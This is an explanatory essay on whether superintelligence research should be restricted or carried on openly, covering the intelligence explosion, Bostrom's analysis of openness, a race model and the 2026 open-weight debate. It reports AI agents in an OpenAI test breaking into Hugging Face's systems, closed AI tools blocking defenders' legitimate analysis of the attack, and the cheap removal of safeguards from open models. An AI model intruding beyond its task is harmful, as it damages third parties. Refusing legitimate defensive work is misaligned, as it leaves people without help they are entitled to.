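# Should the pursuit of superhuman machine intelligence be restricted or carried on in the open, and can the search for knowledge be stopped?

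## What is in dispute

Superintelligence is a machine system that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several companies say they are trying to build one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists among them OpenAI, Meta and Safe Superintelligence, which plans no other product. People disagree about whether these companies should continue. Some want the research to proceed openly and under close watch, because they think human curiosity will drive it forward whatever anyone decides. Others want governments to ban it or slow it down, and object that calling it inevitable excuses people from restraint they could exercise. Some researchers think the debate is premature because superintelligence is too remote or too poorly defined.

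The idea has had several names. Sam Altman wrote of "superhuman machine intelligence" in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a 2015 blog post in which he called its development probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In *Machine intelligence, part 2* he discussed the need for regulation and guessed that the technology was still decades away. Later that year he helped found OpenAI. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most of the tasks people do, which is weaker than superintelligence. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers release new ones every few months, so the models that qualify keep changing, and developers may use a frontier model in-house before releasing it.

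### Good's ultraintelligent machine

*Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) traces the worry about superhuman machine intelligence to Alan Turing, who remarked in 1951 that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Turing supposed that people might keep such machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, but he still expected the species to feel "greatly humbled". I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed how machines might become that intelligent.

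Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then advance explosively, faster than any science ever had. He guessed the date would be 1978.

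The most quoted version is in Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which he finished in 1964 and later writers usually date to 1965. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. This process, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors that then do the same, is now called recursive self-improvement.

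An intelligence explosion could start with a machine that falls short of Good's definition. The machine would only have to surpass people at designing machines, not at everything, which is why people now watch how much of their own work AI companies hand over to AI. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code its engineers merge. That is still far from an explosion, because engineers decide what to merge and code is only one part of research. The argument also assumes that each improvement does not make the next one much harder to find, which Good did little to defend.

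Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He opened the same paper with the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine early, but by 1998 he had changed his mind. In a biographical note he wrote for an award that year, which Barrat reproduces in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought nobody could prevent the machines from taking over, because of international competition, and he compared people to lemmings.

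AI has since advanced enough to make the question practical. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Independent groups confirmed the proof by computer within a day. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) describes the hypothesis as the latest of hundreds of long-standing mathematical problems that people have solved with AI since September.

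### Four meanings of "open"

People who call for AI research to be open may be asking for different things. Some want researchers to publish papers, proofs and training techniques that anyone can use. Some want open weights, which means that developers publish the trained numbers that make up a model so that anyone can run or alter it. Others want developers to tell inspectors or the public what they have built and how it behaved in tests, without handing over the system. Openness can also be political, meaning that the public has a say in whether the work proceeds at all.

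Open results, open models, public control and wide distribution do not always go together. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge published his proof for anyone to check, but had made it with an internal version of Claude that was not open. In 1962, Good wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. This would have meant public control without wide distribution.

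When OpenAI was founded, Altman wanted AI "made freely available to everyone", as quoted in Elektor's *OpenAI*, so that no single entity would become vastly more powerful than any human. Within days, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) objected with a parable about a cheap nuclear device that destroys a hemisphere unless its maker builds it exactly right. To stop any country from monopolising the weapon, well-meaning elites send the instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed. Whether superintelligence resembles the device is part of the dispute, but the parable does show that sharing a technology to prevent a monopoly does not reduce the fear of an accident, and may make it worse.

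Someone persuaded by the parable can still favour disclosure, and might want more of it. Disclosure lets more people check a system, whereas publishing methods and weights lets more people build or run one. "Openly and under close watch" therefore combines two aims that can conflict. If an inspector finds a fault in a model that runs only on a company's own computers, the inspector can ask the company to switch it off, but once thousands of strangers have copies of the weights, no single party can shut them all down.

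### From "it will happen" to "do it openly"

The usual case for going ahead runs in five steps, each of which raises a question of its own.

1. People are curious, and they want to know whether they can build a mind more capable than their own. (Is curiosity what drives this research, or do money and rivalry drive it?)
2. Nobody can suppress curiosity. (Have governments or scientists stopped dangerous research before?)
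3. So the research will happen, and superintelligence will come of it. (Does the history of halted research bear this out, and is superintelligence achievable at all?)
4. So restriction is futile or harmful. (Does "it will happen anyway" excuse anyone from restraint?)
5. So developers should do the research openly, and outsiders should watch it closely. (Does outside monitoring find and stop dangerous work, and who has the right to choose this course?)

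This list contains three kinds of claim. The first, the inevitability claim, is a prediction that someone will build superintelligence whatever any person, company or government decides. The second is an inference that, because this will happen, there is no point in restricting it. The third is a policy that developers should work in the open. A person can accept the prediction and reject the inference, or support the policy for unrelated reasons.

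People who agree that AI development can't be stopped draw very different policies from that prediction. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, told Big Think that nobody could halt it in practice, and he took this as a reason to build AI as open-source software. Good was just as sure in 1998 that nobody could stop it, but he was gloomy about it and drew no policy from it. The people whom Amadori and colleagues group under the "dominance doctrine" expect superintelligence within years and expect its first owner to gain overwhelming military and economic power, so they want their own side to get there first. Since that is hardly an argument for publishing everything, Goertzel must have a further reason for openness, and much of it comes from distrust of companies that answer to shareholders.

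The opening step is weaker than it looks, because even enthusiasts cite motives other than curiosity. Goertzel lists economic advantage alongside curiosity as a reason research will continue. He also told Liron Shapira, in *Dr. Ben Goertzel vs. Liron Shapira*, that over his career his own motives had shifted from pure curiosity towards a belief that beneficial superintelligence may be needed to save humanity from itself. Good, in his note, blamed international competition. These other motives matter because laws and treaties already try to govern money and rivalry, with mixed success, whereas no one has a plausible way to outlaw curiosity.

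Building a technology also costs far more than wondering about it. The Korea Times cites a calculation by the historian Alex Wellerstein that Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the atomic bomb, took 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget, while 80 percent went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that with only scientists there would have been no bomb. Four technology companies alone expect to make roughly $760 billion in capital investments in 2026. A government that could not suppress curiosity might still be able to restrict spending on that scale. The claim that "nobody can suppress curiosity" does not settle whether it would do so, or whether rivals would follow.

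"It will happen" is also ambiguous. It may mean that someone will eventually build superintelligence, or that the current companies will build it in the next few years. A restriction could delay those companies even if it couldn't prevent superintelligence from eventually being built, and anyone who thinks safety research needs more time would value the delay.

### The positions

- Advocates of open research under close monitoring want developers to publish their work and outsiders to inspect it, and some would add open weights.
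- Those who hold that the search for knowledge cannot be stopped, a case that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has taken up in essays, think the remaining choice is how the work goes ahead and who leads it.
- Supporters of prohibition, among them the signatories of the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, want a legal ban on developing superintelligence, permanent or until stated conditions are met.
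- Supporters of pacing want to slow the growth of AI capability without halting it, so that safety work can keep up, and they want outside inspectors to check that developers comply.
- Believers in a decisive lead want their own country or alliance to build superintelligence before its rivals do.
- Sceptics think superintelligence is not a realistic prospect, or not one near enough to make policy about.

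Disagreement about how dangerous AI is may owe less to values than to differing views of what will happen and why. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides differed over forecasts and over what causes what, but rarely over present facts. Yann LeCun, an optimist and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast AI capabilities will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. The guests of one podcast are a narrow sample, and they were discussing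 only how dangerous AI is. Values probably matter more to the question of who may decide to run the risk.

### The view that superintelligence is not a realistic prospect

After the Riemann proof, Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports LeCun's answer that there is still no car that can drive itself everywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. Other users replied that driverless cars already carry paying customers, and that the teenager had 17 years of training. Those replies are fair, but LeCun is right on the main point, because superintelligence means essentially all cognitive tasks and no single result can establish that.

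Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus made the general form of this argument earlier in 2026, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argued that general intelligence, as researchers originally understood it, is robust and flexible competence across unfamiliar situations, and that strong scores on particular tasks do not add up to it. They already granted that AI had solved some open mathematical problems, so the later proofs do not refute them. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* leaves open how widely the skill behind the Riemann proof applies. It may not carry far beyond mathematics and coding, or it may be close to the skill that makes AI models themselves better, which could speed up progress.

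Sceptics who point to a particular thing AI cannot do have fared worse. *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* (Donovan, 2025) described language models as bad at mathematics less than a year before they began solving its most famous problems. Expert forecasters did little better. According to Understanding AI, a panel of people with strong forecasting records gave a 10 percent chance that another of the Millennium problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, would be solved by the end of 2026, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. None of this proves that superintelligence is near, but it makes it hard to say with confidence that it is decades away.

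Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on AI's social impact at Stanford, doubts the concept itself. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, he argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement, closer to beauty than to a measurable quantity, and that a ban would have no clear object because no test separates a superintelligent system from an ordinary one. This is a real problem for anyone who wants a ban, but a weak reason to think superintelligence impossible. Good's definition doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence, because it compares machines and people activity by activity. The lack of a clear line would also mean that nobody can be sure superintelligence is far away.

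Kaplan also denies that self-improvement can run away. A programmer might cut the time a browser takes to fetch a page from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth of a second, but the gains must stop somewhere because no browser can fetch a page before the user asks for it. He argues that virtually every process levels off in this way. He may be right, but the example does not show where the limit on research ability lies, and a process that levels off far above human ability would still be worrying. In 1962 Good considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling low enough to rule out his intelligence explosion, and thought it "odds on" that it did not.

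The more troublesome objection to Good's argument concerns bottlenecks, and it accepts the 2026 mathematics results. The Korea Times argues that AI excels where data are plentiful and feedback is fast and clear, as in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting. Where results are slow or messy, as in the search for cancer cures, even an intelligent system has to wait for them. Progress can also get harder over time. Since the early 1970s, the number of researchers it takes to double the density of computer chips has grown more than 18-fold. This bears directly on the assumption that Good left undefended. But the objection is a better argument against sudden unlimited power than against superintelligence itself, because a machine could outperform people at every cognitive task and still have to wait for the results of a clinical trial.

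Sceptics also disagree about what to do. Kaplan opposes a ban but wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems. The computer scientist Cal Newport goes further in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He holds that nobody has any idea how to build a superintelligent machine, and he dismisses recursive self-improvement as a trope that futurists have peddled since the 1960s. Yet he wants someone to intervene against the companies pursuing it, because he thinks people who believe that humanity's fate depends on winning a race grow careless about the damage they do. His example is an OpenAI hacking test in the summer of 2026, in which AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kaplan takes the same incident as evidence that AI has no goals of its own, since the system pursued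 the task OpenAI had set and then reported its results.

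## The case for open research under close monitoring

Ben Goertzel argued for open research in a talk for Big Think. The talk seems to date from Donald Trump's first term, since he imagines President Trump banning AI research. He argued that people have always built things whose consequences they could not foresee. The first farmers did not expect cities, and the first people to use language did not expect differential calculus. He said either invention could have led to everyone's death, and he saw superhuman AI as another step of this kind. He also argued that if the United States banned the research, China would carry on, and if both banned it, Africa would. People could still choose the direction of the work, and he hoped to make his open-source project, OpenCog, "the Linux of AGI". Linux is a free operating system that programmers develop in public. People around the world would likewise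 adapt OpenCog to local needs and put their own values into it.

Goertzel said there was "no solid guarantee" that this would make superintelligence safe, only a gut feeling that the problem was hard enough without rivalry between countries and companies. The comparison with farming and language is not very reassuring, because only a species that had survived its inventions could make that comparison.

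Goertzel and later advocates run several arguments together, and these support different kinds of openness.

### More eyes find more faults

Goertzel thought that having more people examine a program can sometimes make it more reliable. His evidence was Linux, which he said had fewer bugs than Windows or Apple's operating system. Technology companies made the same argument in July 2026 in an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also signed by Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. They wrote that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, whereas anyone can test an open model and suggest repairs. The letter began with 25 signatories, and Willison later counted 235 companies in *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

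Openly released models are harder to inspect and repair than open-source software. A programmer can read Linux line by line, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read that way, so researchers have to work out what a model will do by testing it and probing its internal activity. Having the weights helps them, because they can run experiments that a company's chat window doesn't allow and repeat them on exactly the same version. Repair is harder because someone who downloaded a model to help with a crime has no reason to update it, whereas most Linux users want the new version when its maintainers fix a fault.

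The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), gives a better reason to involve outsiders. Developers get frequent, objective feedback about whether their system works but much less about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Outsiders can correct that bias. They may also care more about safety, since everyone benefits from it and the developer's staff have stronger private reasons to work on performance. But Bostrom points out that secrecy also stops outsiders from making a system more capable. Openness therefore helps only if outsiders contribute more to safety than to capability.

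### Secrecy concentrates power

People feared concentrated power before the current companies took the lead. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, thought many people were justifiably afraid of letting a few decide the values of an AGI. Elon Musk, in a 2015 remark that Bostrom quotes, said the best defence against the misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible. Goertzel wanted the whole human race to own it, and thought open-source software came closest to that. The companies behind the July letter made a more commercial argument, that if a few providers run all the advanced models, their customers have little bargaining power and one failure can affect everyone who depends on them.

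Monitoring works only if somebody outside the monitored organization can act on what the monitors find. A company or state that alone controlled a superintelligence might be able to ignore everyone else, which is probably the strongest reason to distrust a purely closed system.

But publishing methods does not distribute the computers needed to use them. Bostrom reasons that if all developers have the same algorithms, they will differ mostly in computing power and data, so influence over superintelligence would more closely follow existing wealth and political power. That would not amount to ownership by the whole human race, though someone might still prefer it to control by whichever laboratory happens to make the crucial discovery. Bostrom also argues that openness would help a small group to win if computing power is already plentiful and only one idea is missing, because the group could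 add that idea to everybody else's published work.

NVIDIA sells the chips these models run on, so it profits when more organisations run their own. This interest does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to ask who would hold power if the models were freely available but the hardware was not.

### "Only outlaws will develop it"

Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) responds to the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban until scientists broadly agree that development would be safe and the public supports it. The essayist expects a Western ban to move the research rather than end it. China would speed up and could gain a monopoly, North Korea and Iran might work in secret, and criminals might build their own versions from leaked code. The essayist warns that "if ASI [artificial superintelligence] is outlawed, only outlaws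 will develop it", since a ban would suppress open, collaborative work in democracies and leave the field to people whom nobody can inspect.

The essayist also cites the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the main companies carried on. This is good evidence that signatures alone do not stop companies, but much weaker evidence about whether laws would, because no government made the pause a legal requirement.

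The warning about China is a stronger argument against a ban in one country or alliance than against an agreement that China joins. The warning about criminals is less convincing. A gang would struggle to pay for or hide the data centres that frontier models require, which is presumably why the gangs in the essay start from leaked code. But if leaked code is that dangerous, publishing code would give gangs the same material without a leak. If the warning is right, it is a reason to keep research where inspectors can reach it and not to release model weights openly.

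The essayist proposes a "good" superintelligence that would watch for rogue systems and neutralise them, much as antivirus software deals with viruses. Somebody would have to build it before anyone built a bad one and be sure that it was good, and the essayist gives no method for either. The essayist would oppose any ban regardless of these practical points, because he or she regards the creation of "superintelligent mind children" as humanity's cosmic duty.

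### Defenders need the same tools as attackers

The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face gave advocates of open research their best example. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with closed AI tools, which blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on their own computers. It helped them analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, which announced a coalition that develops open tools for cyber defence.

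A closed developer could have prevented part of this problem by checking who was asking and giving genuine defenders fuller access. But Hugging Face would still have needed permission in the middle of an emergency, and the attacking agents belonged to one of the leading closed developers. A company has good reason not to rely on a firm for its defence when that firm's systems are attacking it.

Attackers can download the same models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China describe a series of breaches at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

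So the argument depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more when both have the same tools, which may vary by field. A software company can repair a flaw within days of finding it, but a defence against a biological threat may take far longer, a worry also raised in the dispute over publishing bird-flu experiments. Bostrom imagines a harmful microbe that is cheap to engineer and prohibitively expensive to protect against. If such a microbe is possible, each additional group able to make it raises the chance that someone will release it, and equal access for defenders does little to help. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports a statement by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who thinks attackers have a built-in advantage in both cyber and biological attacks.

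### Why "open" and "closely monitored" pull apart

The companies behind NVIDIA's letter advocate open weights, but they concede the main difficulty, which is that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and modified versions can hardly be traced or reversed. Users can also remove the safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that doing so for one of the most capable open models costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

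Inspectors cannot shut down every copy of an open model, and they would struggle to find them all. They could concentrate on large data centres, where most of the heavy use takes place, but a firm can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that other firms buy. The two House committees investigated for seven months, using document requests and classified briefings, and concluded that much of the American use of Chinese open models is hard to track. If Congress can't find out which companies use a model, probably no one can check what each copy is doing.

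Publishing a model's weights also can't be undone, while a developer that keeps them private can still publish them later. This is a reason to wait whenever a model's dangers are uncertain, even for someone who expects the model to turn out harmless.

"Openly and under close watch" makes more sense if it means that developers publish their safety methods, test results and plans, and let inspectors in, but keep the weights of their most capable models private. In November 2026, for instance, OpenAI announced that assessors from four outside organisations would work inside the company. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that safety researchers called the assessors' access too narrow. Goertzel would probably object, rightly, that this arrangement leaves the companies in charge.

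### Bostrom on the short run and the long run

Bostrom favours openness in the near term but is much more doubtful about it as superintelligence approaches. Writing in 2017, he expected published code and research to let more people use existing techniques at little cost over the next few years. He thought nearly any increase in openness during that period would be desirable, except in special cases such as the code for autonomous weapons.

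The medium term is harder to judge because openness changes the incentive to invest. A company that has to give away its discoveries may spend less on making them. But researchers like to publish, since it builds their reputations, and companies that let them do so find it easier to recruit. Companies also need to do original research to understand other people's. Bostrom concluded that a developer who chooses to be more open probably speeds up progress, but that the effect of requiring everyone to be open is unclear.

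He considers two long-run problems. The control problem is how to design an advanced AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who control it to use it for the common good. Openness might affect both by speeding up AI, but he thinks this effect is fairly weak. Faster progress would help people alive now, since almost 1 percent of the population dies each year and superintelligence might save many of them. It would also leave less time for safety research. Safety researchers already publish much of their work, so they would gain less than others from a general move towards openness.

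He worries most about a closer race. If a control method takes six months to build and test, and this work can begin only once the rest of the system is finished, a developer with a two-year lead can stop to do it. But a developer whose rivals have the same code may lose the lead by stopping, perhaps to someone less careful. The same pressure applies if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. The more competitors there are, the more likely at least one is to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

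An advocate might answer that many AIs would keep one another in check. Bostrom replies that openness could make this less likely, because developers who share code may build systems with the same flaw. A balance among AIs also might not protect people, just as competition among modern humans did not protect the other human species that once lived alongside them.

He therefore judges each kind of openness separately. Sharing safety techniques is good if it does not reveal too much else. Openness about goals and governance is also generally good, because rivals who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to rush. Openness about capabilities is mixed, since it helps society prepare but may intensify the race. Publishing science and source code does little harm while superintelligence is far off, because the information would spread anyway, but it becomes dangerous when superintelligence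 is close.

This suggests starting open and closing later, but Bostrom objects that a developer who keeps the right to close has not credibly promised to share superintelligence, and that promise was one of the main reasons for openness. Goertzel hoped that open development would keep AI out of the competition between companies and countries. But if Bostrom is right, openness about methods would bring in more competitors and leave the leader less room to be careful.

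### A race in which knowledge adds to the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this worry into a small mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *µ* is large, capability decides who wins, but when *µ* is small, a team can greatly improve its chances by taking fewer precautions.

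A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 no team minds who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Now suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε.

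1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/*µ*.
2. It would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*.
3. The gain and the cost balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

More teams or more enmity therefore means less safety.

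When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level, *s*, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff would be about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between teams. The second team gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* is no greater than Δ/*e*, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

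In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take more risks. A team of capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a limit of 1.

With some sample values, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *µ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
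| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every column because a team that knows nothing cannot tell when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take one. Full public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in the last column, where enmity is lower and cutting corners greatly improves a team's chance of winning, so it is not always the worst case. With five bitter rivals, knowledge makes little difference because the number of teams already makes the race dangerous.

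The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure *µ* or *e* for real companies. The no-information case is also no longer achievable. In 2013 Armstrong and his co-authors thought it was close to reality, because researchers did not know how hard AI was or which approach would work. Today developers test their own models and can try their rivals' models as soon as those go on sale.

The formula Δ/*e* is probably the most useful part of the model for judging open research. Publishing methods tends to shrink the leader's advantage, Δ, which leaves the leader less room to take safety precautions. But Armstrong and colleagues list shared technology and joint projects among the ways to build trust, which would lower the enmity between teams, *e*. The model does not determine which effect is larger. It also omits the main benefit that advocates claim for openness, which is that outsiders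 can find faults.

The model suggests that the kind of monitoring matters. Observers who only publish each team's progress may make the race worse, while inspectors who could hold every team to an agreed level of safety would remove any advantage in cutting corners.

### Open-weight models in 2026

In July 2026 Perrigo gave the common view that open models were three to six months behind closed ones. The policy analyst Yusuf Mahmood (2026), in testimony to the House's select committee on China, cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models, many of which are open, had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. The gap may be smaller in hacking. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding, from September, that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which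 its developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

These lags are close to the six months in Bostrom's example. If a closed developer stopped for half a year to install a control method, anyone might by then be able to download a model about as capable as its own. Keeping weights private still delays public access, though only by months, and banks and software companies can use that time to repair their systems.

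The size of the lag may also depend on the leaders' own progress. According to the committees, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. Training one model on another's outputs is known as distillation, and the companies behind the July letter defend it as a legitimate and widely used technique. If Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distillation, they would find it harder to overtake leaders who had paused, and the leaders would lose less by pausing than the lag suggests.

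Chinese companies make most of the open models that American businesses use. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, looks at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In August, 60 percent of its American requests, measured by the amount of text, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to switch to a cheaper model, so the figure may overstate open models' share of the whole market. But it also leaves out companies that run models on their own machines. American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text.

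Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each. It thinks it could replace most of them easily, but that one would take six months. Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, and has told the committees that it may phase out such models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

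The committees' Republican chairmen published their findings on 20 November. They compare the models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. A model would be harder to remove than a radio on a tower. The chairmen also warn that a model's behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary tests miss. Uren finds this part of the report "a bit handwavy" because any AI system can have hidden flaws, and he notes that DoorDash already treats its models' outputs as untrusted. He thinks the greater risk is that American developers cannot compete on price.

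The chairmen want Chinese models out of federal systems and federal contract work, but they recommend a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to American frontier models for training. This would reduce dependence on China, but the American models would be no easier to recall than Chinese ones.

### What the advocates reply

Defenders of open weights reply that closing models does not remove the dangers. In NVIDIA's announcement, the coalition grants that people can misuse open models and strip out their safeguards, but adds that determined attackers will go after closed systems too. It wants openness combined with rigorous testing, quick repairs and clear rules against malicious use. It also argues that much of an AI agent's safety depends on things outside the weights, such as its permissions, its logs and the software that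 connects it to other systems. An organisation can inspect and control all of these on its own computers. Such controls help a bank use an open model safely, but they don't protect it from attackers, who will run their own copy without them.

The advocates' argument about enforcement is stronger. Anyone can already download the Chinese models. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC an outright American ban might conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. He and another analyst thought that rules for government contractors would be more workable. But the difficulty of withdrawing public models does not show that developers should publish more capable ones.

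Amodei has proposed something between a ban and unrestricted release. Anthropic did not sign the July letter, but Perrigo reports that Amodei said he had never advocated a ban on open weights and would not support one. He wants governments to test every model above a certain capability level before release, whether open or closed, and to use the results to judge whether open models carry extra risk.

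Testing before release suits open models particularly well because no one can stop them afterward. Testers would have to judge what a model can do with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them. They would also need China's cooperation, since most of the leading open models come from there. The Chinese government is reportedly considering limits on foreign access to its most advanced models, so the supply of frontier open weights may shrink whatever American regulators decide.

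## The case that the search for knowledge cannot be stopped

Advocates of open research mostly assume that nobody can stop the work, and argue about how to do it. Those who defend this assumption give several reasons. Scientists' curiosity may be too strong to restrain. Discoveries may come whenever the groundwork is ready, whoever makes them. Science may eventually find everything that is possible, or competition between companies and countries may leave nobody free to stop. These arguments support different predictions, and someone who accepts one may have no reason to accept another.

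### Curiosity

The best-known statement of the argument from curiosity is Robert Oppenheimer's speech to the scientists of Los Alamos on 2 November 1945, shortly after he resigned as the laboratory's director. Explaining why they had built the atomic bomb, he called the work "an organic necessity" and said, "If you are a scientist, you cannot stop such a thing" (*Farewell, Los Alamos*, published by Los Alamos in 2023). He said scientists believe it is good to find out how the world works and to give humanity the greatest possible power over it. He thought they resisted the idea that their work "must be watched and managed" because it conflicted with the philosophy they lived by.

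His own account of their motives was more mixed. He listed the fear that the enemy would get the bomb before the Allies did first, then curiosity and a sense of adventure, and then the arguments that the world ought to know what was possible and that the United States was the safest place to find out. The fear faded as victory began to look certain, but the work continued. This gives his point some support, though a large wartime project is also hard to stop once it is under way.

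Later in the speech he proposed an interim agreement between nations. A joint commission would develop atomic energy, scientists would move between countries, and nobody would make bombs. He wanted physics to stay free but still hoped that governments would agree not to build the weapon. With superintelligence, it is harder to pursue the knowledge without building the machine, because the only sure way to find out whether such a machine is possible may be to make one.

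In 1954 Oppenheimer told a government hearing on his security clearance that people who see something "technically sweet" go ahead with it, and argue about what to do with it only once it has worked. People often quote the remark without its context, which is in the transcript in Polenberg (2002), *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. In October 1949 Oppenheimer chaired a committee that advised the Atomic Energy Commission on whether to rush development of a hydrogen bomb. Its members thought that an imaginative, concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon, but they unanimously advised against an all-out programme. He testified that they objected because they disliked the weapon, not because they doubted it could be made. The design ideas then improved, and Oppenheimer said he could not imagine the committee writing in the same tone if it had known in 1949 what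 it learned by early 1951.

This supports a narrower claim than the famous remark. Scientists advised against a weapon they considered feasible while its design was still doubtful, and their chairman suspected that a better design would have weakened their resolve. If he was right, scientists find restraint easiest before a line of research begins to succeed, so AI researchers, whose work is already succeeding, would find it harder to restrain themselves now. But he was describing what tempts scientists, and it was President Truman who decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb.

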